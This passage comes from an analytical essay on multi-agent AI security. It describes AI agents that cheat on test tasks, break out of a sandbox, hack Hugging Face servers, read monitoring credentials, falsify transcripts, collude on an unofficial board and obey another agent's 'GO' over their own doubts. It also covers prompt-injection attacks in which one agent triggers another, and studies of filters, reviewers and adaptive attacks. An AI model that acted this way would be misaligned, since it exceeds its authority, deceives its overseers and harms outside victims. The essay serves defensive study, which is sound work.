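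Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The break-in gained them nothing. Most of them had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained it, which it did not.

### A group that organised itself

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack on Hugging Face. That is more than half of the agents that used the board, but a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

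One agent became a coordinator. While active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board, and other agents divided up its assignments and passed them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine agents had received work that traced back to it. The agents had organised themselves around a hub that nobody designed or wanted. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to get information for the rest. CPO Magazine describes a "recruiter" agent that looked for agents with few resources left and persuaded them to run such experiments.

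Agents also took instructions from each other too readily. One had planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after recognising that this was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The researchers who pressed Ash for its owner's emails had used urgency in much the same way.

Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Optimists about groups of agents hope for checks like these, but they didn't stop the attack. Each agent that refused removed only itself, so the attack could continue as long as any agent was willing, as in the version of the earlier five-agent example where the attacker needs only one agent.

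Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. This is plausible, since agents built directly on each other's discoveries, but neither Wijk and colleagues nor OpenAI report running the same tests without a board. The transcripts they studied came only from agents that had used the board, so they can't show how the other agents behaved.

Lone agents do some of the same things. On 13 May, an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face login that someone had left exposed on the internet. Willison quotes a report in which the UK AI Security Institute found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two of its security tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, and created a second account to pose as another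 person who supported it. So agents don't need a group to leave a test and act on real systems. The group probably added scale and persistence, because a discovery made in one run remained available to agents in the next.

### Warnings that nobody connected

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
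|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note on the package server | |
| Late May | Used the board and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | Responders followed an alert to the message board; on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders took the server offline, withdrew the shared login and began repairs |
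| 7–8 July | Built a new board | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | OpenAI followed an alert and connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI writes that the existence of the board and the significance of the messages "were not apparent to leaders" who handled the July outage. But responders had identified the board on 27 June, and another team had seen it in use a month before that.

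The July repairs dealt with the problem those people could see, a compromised server. OpenAI's rebuild happened to erase the board but didn't remove its cause, because the agents still had impossible tasks and a shared server. They had a new board within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that agents in earlier runs had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

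The operators of this system had plenty of time to respond, unlike those of the tightly coupled plants in Perrow's theory. The break-in came more than six weeks after the first sighting of the board and two weeks after the alert on 27 June. The operators had difficulty understanding what the alerts meant and deciding who should act on them. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*, which collects reports on the episode, includes a New York Times article about two employees who had warned top executives about security months earlier.

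According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), OpenAI apparently did not know that its agents had hacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. The two companies connected the breach to OpenAI's agents three days later, when credentials from OpenAI's investigation matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced.

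OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so this incident is an easy test. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, didn't prevent it. The more relevant change may be a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

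Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated.

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could examine, and they never saw some of the agents' communication. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their counts are therefore approximate, but the main sequence of events doesn't depend on those counts, because OpenAI and Hugging Face each found evidence of it in their own systems.

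### Independent safeguards and messages between agents

OpenAI's main security lesson is that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent safeguards. Extra safeguards add little if one weakness defeats them all, as with the agents voting on a payment.

OpenAI's safeguards were less separate than they looked. One package server connected tests the company had meant to keep apart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitoring tool gives less protection if the agents it watches can get its credentials.

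OpenAI also concludes that communication between agents is not a problem in itself. It trains its models to hand work to sub-agents and exchange messages with them through an official tool. It believes that the improvised board grew out of this training, because the agents had learned that cooperation helps and tried it where nobody had set up a way to do so. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. This fits OpenAI's explanation without proving it. If it is right, training agents to work well in official teams can make them more likely to form unofficial ones.

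For the test, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, and had let them reason for far longer than its products allow. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI restored the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' models use. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often this would happen in a product. But OpenAI had tested its sandboxes and believed them secure. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta found their models hacking real systems during tests.

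### An agent that could start another agent

In August 2026, the security company Pillar Security described a case with a hypothetical outside attacker in *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026). The case involved a public code repository where Google develops a toolkit for building agents. The repository itself used two kinds of agents. One kind read and commented on code changes and bug reports, which anyone could submit. The other had more authority and started only when a trusted project member requested it in a comment.

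The maintainers ran the public agent under a user account that counted as a trusted member. An outsider could therefore start the privileged agent by getting the public agent to write a suitable comment. Lisichkin built a copy of the set-up and showed that a prompt injection could do this. The attacker could then make a malicious code change look as if a person had requested a review and an agent had approved it.

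In *«Агент против агента»* ("Agent against agent"), Antipov (2026) calls the scheme "agent recruits agent". The phrase is misleading, because a person wrote the request and the first agent only relayed it. The description better fits the OpenAI incident, in which no human directed the recruiting agent.

Lisichkin describes the finding as the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The weakness was in a live repository, where another researcher had already got the public agent to post a harmless test phrase. But Lisichkin ran the full attack only in a copy of the repository, and reports no malicious use. Google strengthened the repository's security but paid no reward, reasoning that a human maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious change.

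Lisichkin concludes that each part was defensible in isolation and that the weakness lay in the connection between them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues similarly claim that agents that are each safe alone can form an unsafe system. Lisichkin's argument is only partly convincing here, because one part was itself a configuration error. An agent that takes in text from strangers should not have a trusted member's account, as Lisichkin also advises. According to Antipov, a separate bot account might have prevented most of the attack.

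A simple script with no language model would have had the same weakness if it copied strangers' text into comments under the same account. Security engineers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which an unauthorized person gets an authorized program to act for them. But the error mattered more because a second agent trusted the account. Without that agent, the injection would have produced little more than an odd comment.

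The case also shows a limit of having ordinary software check the sender's account, which was a remedy for the impersonation of Ash's owner. Google's software did check the account, which was genuine, but the check could establish only who had posted the comment, not whose instructions were in it.

The maintainers also repeated the mistake over the weekend after Lisichkin first found the problem, when they added two more automated procedures to the repository. Anyone could trigger the first, and it could start the second, which wrote code. These procedures had access to Google credentials, so the possible damage was greater, though Lisichkin couldn't tell from outside how much those credentials allowed. Checking such a system once is not enough if its owners keep adding connections.

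### Counts of AI-assisted attacks

Government agencies and security companies see many more attacks than any researcher can study. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined software built for red-teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the firm was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents.

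These attacks are made with AI and mostly hit ordinary software. A rise in them shows that attackers can now make more attempts at lower cost, which affects every system connected to the internet, including those that agents run on. It doesn't show that AI systems, or systems with many agents, are easy to break into.

The NCSC's explanation doesn't depend on the targets being complex. It said that none of the weaknesses was new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the tools gave attackers no capability that was previously out of reach. The tools work faster than a person, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. In one case CyberScoop describes, an agent given very basic instructions broke into a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes through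 a long-familiar type of flaw.

Thorough searching puts large systems at a disadvantage because they have more parts, which is a simpler reason than the ones Perrow gave. Suppose each internet-facing service has a 1% chance of containing an old, unrepaired flaw, independently of the others. A firm with 10 such services has about a 10% chance of having at least one flaw, and a firm with 500 has a chance of more than 99%. A human attacker might look at only a few of the 500, but the NCSC describes tools that try everything a target has on the internet in quick succession. Good practice would still stop the attack, but the larger firm has to apply it without a mistake in 500 places. The danger in this example would be the same if the services never interacted.

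The reported rise is also hard to interpret. CyberScoop and Martin give no figures for it. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities than before, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Both reports can be true. Attackers may be using AI for break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. Investigators may also need weeks to establish that an attack used AI.

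Attack counts also depend on what defenders can detect. The NCSC says today's attackers' tools are noisy and easy to spot, and warns that future ones may be stealthier. If attackers switched to those, the number of recorded attacks could fall even while the real number rose.

### Why neither cases nor counts give a rate

Finding out whether multi-agent systems are breached more often than single agents requires dividing the number of breaches for each type of system by the number of systems of that type at risk. Breach counts are incomplete, and nobody knows how many systems of either type are at risk.

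Suppose a database lists 30 breaches of multi-agent systems and 60 of single agents in a year. The table gives the breach rates under three assumptions about how those counts arose.

| Assumption | Multi-agent systems | Single agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 multi-agent systems and 10,000 single agents in use; victims report every breach | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 of each in use; victims report every breach | 0.3% | 0.6% |
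| 1,000 and 10,000 in use; victims report half of multi-agent breaches and a tenth of the others | 6% | 6% |

The same database is consistent with multi-agent systems being five times as risky as single agents, half as risky or equally risky.

Reporting is uneven. The public learned of the OpenAI incident because an outside victim disclosed it. The agents had been misusing the package server since May, and if they had stopped there, OpenAI might never have published anything. The reports by Anthropic and Meta came in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. One publicised case can prompt other companies to look for similar events or admit to them, so a run of reports may partly reflect more attention.

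There is also no obvious unit to count. The AI Incident Database treats the OpenAI episode as one incident, supported by 12 reports from companies, journalists and researchers. The episode involved about 700 attacking agents, 41 Hugging Face servers, and customers of at least two other technology companies. An analyst could reasonably record it as 1, 3, 41 or 700, depending on whether they count incidents, companies, servers or agents.

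Some lists also mix harm with demonstrations. The OECD's monitor covers both AI incidents and AI hazards, and its entry *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) describes a flaw that Lisichkin, a researcher, found and reported. Including it makes sense for a list of warnings, but using the monitor's total as a number of attacks would count this finding as an attack.

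Even a complete count of incidents, with the total number of systems known, would not show whether complexity caused them. Firms with many agents are probably larger, hold more valuable data and attract more attackers. They may also have better monitoring and so discover more of their breaches. Simple systems are breached too, as the Argentine case shows, so a breach of a complex system is not by itself evidence that complexity was the cause. Separating these influences requires matched comparisons like those in the controlled experiments.

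The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts, which is more informative than most counts because it includes the number of attempts. One attempt could contain several such actions, so the share of attempts with at least one may be lower than 16%. The figure applies only to the models and the two tests that the institute used.

An absence of reports is just as hard to interpret. If Lisichkin is right that nobody had seen one agent exploit another in a production system before 2026, attackers may not have tried it, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded without anyone noticing, as OpenAI's agents did for several days in July.

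## Tests of defences built into a system's structure

Researchers have tested how well several ways of restructuring an agent team protect it. Designers can remove much of a team's fragility without breaking up the team if the fragility comes mainly from careless connections, such as the trusted account that exposed Google's repository. But if it comes from having many parts, every safeguard they add could make the team more fragile.

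### Four measures

The oldest measure is least privilege, which means giving each agent only the tools its job requires. In the payments example, an agent that reads invoices but has no bank connection can't pay anyone, whatever instructions an invoice contains. Jing and colleagues argue that software should enforce such limits, because a safety instruction in a prompt is only more text, which the attacker's text may override.

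A second measure is to record each message's provenance, meaning where it came from. The payment agent could then treat an account number from the firm's supplier register differently from one that arrived by email. After an attack, the record would also help operators find every note based on the forged email. The measure is weakest when agents summarise messages, because the rewritten version may lose the record of its source.

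Designers can also separate the agent that reads untrusted text from the agent that acts. The reading agent has no dangerous tools, and the acting agent never sees the original text. Finally, designers can add a reviewer that checks work before it takes effect. This should help if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the other agents and can block an action, since a final decision-maker that nobody checks is itself a weak point.

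### Separating the reader from the actor

Cheng and Tsao (2026) test separation most directly, in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*. Their agents summarised emails, some of which contained instructions to send a message to an attacker. A single GPT-5-mini agent that could both read and send emails resisted 97.2% of 22,899 attacks. Cheng and Tsao then tried the 649 successful attacks on three other designs.

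| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| One agent that writes its summary in a fixed form | 92 (14.2%) |
| Separate reader and sender | 2 (0.3%) |
| Separate reader and sender, with the fixed form | 0 |

All 649 attacks had succeeded once against the original agent, but models vary from run to run, so some would probably have failed on a second try. The comparison between 92 and 0 is fairer because both designs used the form and faced the same attacks, and it is good evidence that adding an agent can make a system safer. In the safest design, 63.7% of the summaries still contained some of the planted content, but the sender never acted on it.

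This seems to contradict Wang and Mannby, who found that strong models made more mistakes when a weaker sub-agent read for them. But Wang and Mannby tested false statements, while Cheng and Tsao tested commands, which are much less effective when they reach the sender as part of a summary. A form with a field for account numbers can hold a false one, so the payment team would still need to check the number independently.

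### Combining measures in a team of six

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several defences on a simulated team of an orchestrator and five specialists that analyses company filings. They used 14 kinds of attack, with 50 texts each, and recorded how often an agent acted outside its role. The table groups the attacks by the route they took.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator |
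|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Filters around each agent | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Monitoring of message patterns | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four added | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report that the four measures together cut the overall success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the bottom row averages about 3.2%. Each measure worked well on one or two routes and left others almost unchanged, so the combination did better than any single measure.

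Limits on tools reduce the damage that a hijacked agent can do more than they prevent the hijacking. They look weak in the table and didn't stop agents from passing on corrupted results, but no agent managed to use a tool outside its role.

The result for signed messages is hard to explain, since a hijacked agent can still sign its messages. Paul and Nandy also say that signing stops only three of the four kinds of attack on messages between agents. If the fourth kind had kept its original success rate of 28%, the average across all four kinds would have been at least 7%, but they report 2.8%.

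The measures added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds. False alarms may be a bigger problem than this delay. The filter wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless content, and a typical job involved 15 messages between agents. If the filter's mistakes are independent and the rate applies to each message, about 30% of harmless jobs would trigger at least one false alarm.

The models in this test date from 2024, and Paul and Nandy didn't test an agent working alone. Their results suggest that good design can make a team of agents much safer, but they don't show that the team becomes safer than one agent.

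### Adding a reviewer

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, gave teams of agents 164 short programming problems and inserted a malicious function into the code after the coder wrote it. An attack succeeded if the function was still there at the end. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini and the number of model calls each team needed without an attack.

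| Team | Function inserted once | Inserted after every draft | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 100% | 100% | 164 |
| Coder and tester | 92.5% | 100% | 347 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | 1.4% | 6.7% | 529 |

The researchers changed the lone coder's code after its last step and gave it no chance to look again, so the 100% doesn't measure how well it would resist an attack. The useful comparison is between the two teams. The tester only checked whether the program worked, and the malicious function didn't stop it from working. The reviewer read the code and usually objected, although nobody had told it to look for security problems.

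How much a reviewer helped depended on the model. With two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Code Llama 7B, the function survived about 95% of the time when the attacker inserted it after every draft, even with a reviewer. A reviewer that can't recognise the problem uses extra computation but gives little protection.

Bowers and colleagues then replaced the general reviewer with an agent whose only job was to check the finished code for security. The success rate of attacks using a similar malicious function fell to 0% with both GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral, and the agent needed only one extra call per problem. For Mistral, almost all of the reduction came from giving the reviewer a specific responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis teams also did best when one agent was responsible for meeting the safety requirements.

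But the security checker was also a language model that an attacker could mislead. When the researchers added deceptive text aimed at the checker to the code, attacks succeeded up to 72% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini and 87% with Mistral. The programs were also single functions, and a malicious addition would be harder to find in a large project.

### Safety instructions and their cost

Telling every agent to be careful takes less work than restructuring the team. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, a Google study, Roshan and Nagesh (2026) added about 500 tokens (a few hundred words) of security guidelines to all the sub-agents of a coding assistant. The failure rate in single-turn attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%. In 32 attacks that continued over several turns, failures fell only from 24 (75%) to 15 (46.88%).

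Attackers needed more turns to beat the agents that had the guidelines, and succeeded by disguising harmful requests as normal coding work. The guidelines help agents recognise suspicious requests, but help much less when a request looks like their usual work.

Making agents suspicious also has a drawback. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them an instruction that would destroy the laboratory if the others carried it out. They compared two kinds of defence, a safety instruction in each agent's prompt and a "vaccine", which was a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive version, which only encouraged refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged the agent to stop the message from spreading.

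In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how often agents accepted unusual but harmless requests.

| Defence | Laboratory survived | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative. With one version of GPT-4o, the active instruction cut acceptance from 91.7% to 16.7%. A security test alone would not have shown this, because that version stopped every attack.

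The vaccines didn't measurably reduce cooperation, and the active vaccine gave the best protection on average. So the "tax" in the paper's title isn't inevitable. But Peigné and colleagues used only 12 attack texts and models from 2024 or earlier. Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of cooperation, because an agent in a real team might need to question some of them.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied how much one agent trusted another that asked it for information. With Llama-3-8B, the share of conversations in which the agent revealed more than the task required rose from 5% at low trust to 71% at high trust. Splitting the sensitive information among several agents reduced the high-trust share to 38%, and adding a guardian agent reduced it to 36%.

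Xu and colleagues conclude that trust also makes teams more successful at their tasks. But the success rates they give for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to its leakage rates, so their evidence for this benefit is unreliable.

Removing suspicious agents can also hurt a team's performance, because the team loses their skills. In *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), two defences that isolate suspects lowered average task completion to 83% and 78%.

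### Attackers who adapt

Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the undefended team, and Cheng and Tsao selected theirs because they had beaten a single agent. Each pair then used its own attacks to test its defences. This favours the defences, since nobody had adjusted the attacks to get past them.

Suppose a filter stops 95% of the possible wordings of an attack. A test with a fixed list of wordings would show a 5% success rate. But an attacker who tried 50 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of success, would get at least one through 92% of the time, even without learning from the failures.

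*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one, and none held up. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for ten defences of single agents. Its automated attacker saw only whether an attempt had succeeded and had six rounds to improve. With GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones. The gap was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the adapted attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time.

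Defences that restricted the agent's actions resisted attacks better. Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a task, let through 7.7% of the adapted attacks with GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL, which tracks where information came from and controls where it can go, gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work more than any other defence. Progent reduced that ability by at most seven percentage points.

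PIGuard let through 17.3% of adapted attacks when the user's request specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the request left the action to outside text, such as a to-do list on a web page. In the second case, an attacker can write the injection as an ordinary item on the list, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions has little to detect.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to try to make models reveal secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked each reply before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, software can easily recognise secrets that are known in advance, and most harmful actions are harder to recognise.

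Some evidence on adaptive attacks is weaker than it looks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. But the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on a subset of 40 especially vulnerable cases, so the gap between the failure rates exaggerates the effect of adapting the attacks.

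A failed adaptive attack can also make a defence look more robust than it is. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt at such an attack on a new defence. The attacking program never got enough feedback to improve, so the researchers rightly did not count its failure as evidence of robustness.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. But the Google DeepMind researchers found that a more capable automated attacker could still succeed, even against models that other tests had rated as robust. They switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, so their results apply to the models and not to complete products with structural defences.

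Defences designed for teams have had less of this testing. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) reports that the success rate of one such defence, INFA-Guard, fell from 92.5% to 51.8% as eight new types of attack were added. The paper promotes a competing defence, but the single-agent results would also lead us to expect such a decline.

### Safeguards that become weak points

Perrow warned that safeguards add complexity, and the misled security checker is a good example. An attacker who could deceive the checker could get it to approve the malicious code it was supposed to catch.

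Least privilege is different, because it removes connections. Cheng and Tsao's design had more agents than the original but less of what Perrow calls interactive complexity, because an email had fewer ways to cause an action. Perrow's warning applies much more to safeguards that read and interpret untrusted text, such as reviewers, filters and guardian agents. These can still be worth adding, but a firm should assume that attackers will target them, and should keep a limit that doesn't depend on the safeguards' output.

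A safeguard can also work as intended and still leave another route open. In *SoK*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and concluded that protecting one agent or filtering one message is not enough if an attack can reach the same goal another way. They also found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention. Recovery can require more than isolating a hijacked agent, because isolation doesn't revoke the permissions the agent has already passed on.

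### When one agent is safer

Several of the best defences work with a single agent. Ma and colleagues tested Progent and CaMeL on single agents, and any firm can remove a tool that an agent doesn't need. If an agent only answers questions about invoices, removing its bank connection protects the firm's money better than adding a reviewer, and costs nothing.

A single agent is also safer when the alternative is a weaker model doing the reading, or a reviewer that runs on the same model and sees the same evidence. The extra agent would then add cost and another point of attack while catching few additional mistakes. A 2025 Google paper on agent security, quoted by Willison, recommends caution about giving even one agent complicated work, because each planning cycle is another chance for malicious data to take control. Ordinary software can handle tasks whose steps are always the same, such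 as paying a fixed monthly rent, without an agent.

The case for a second agent is strongest when a job requires both reading strangers' text and taking a dangerous action. Even then, researchers don't know how a well-designed team compares with an equally well-defended single agent. Yang and colleagues found 21 evaluations of attacks that could also have been tried on one agent, but only six included that comparison.
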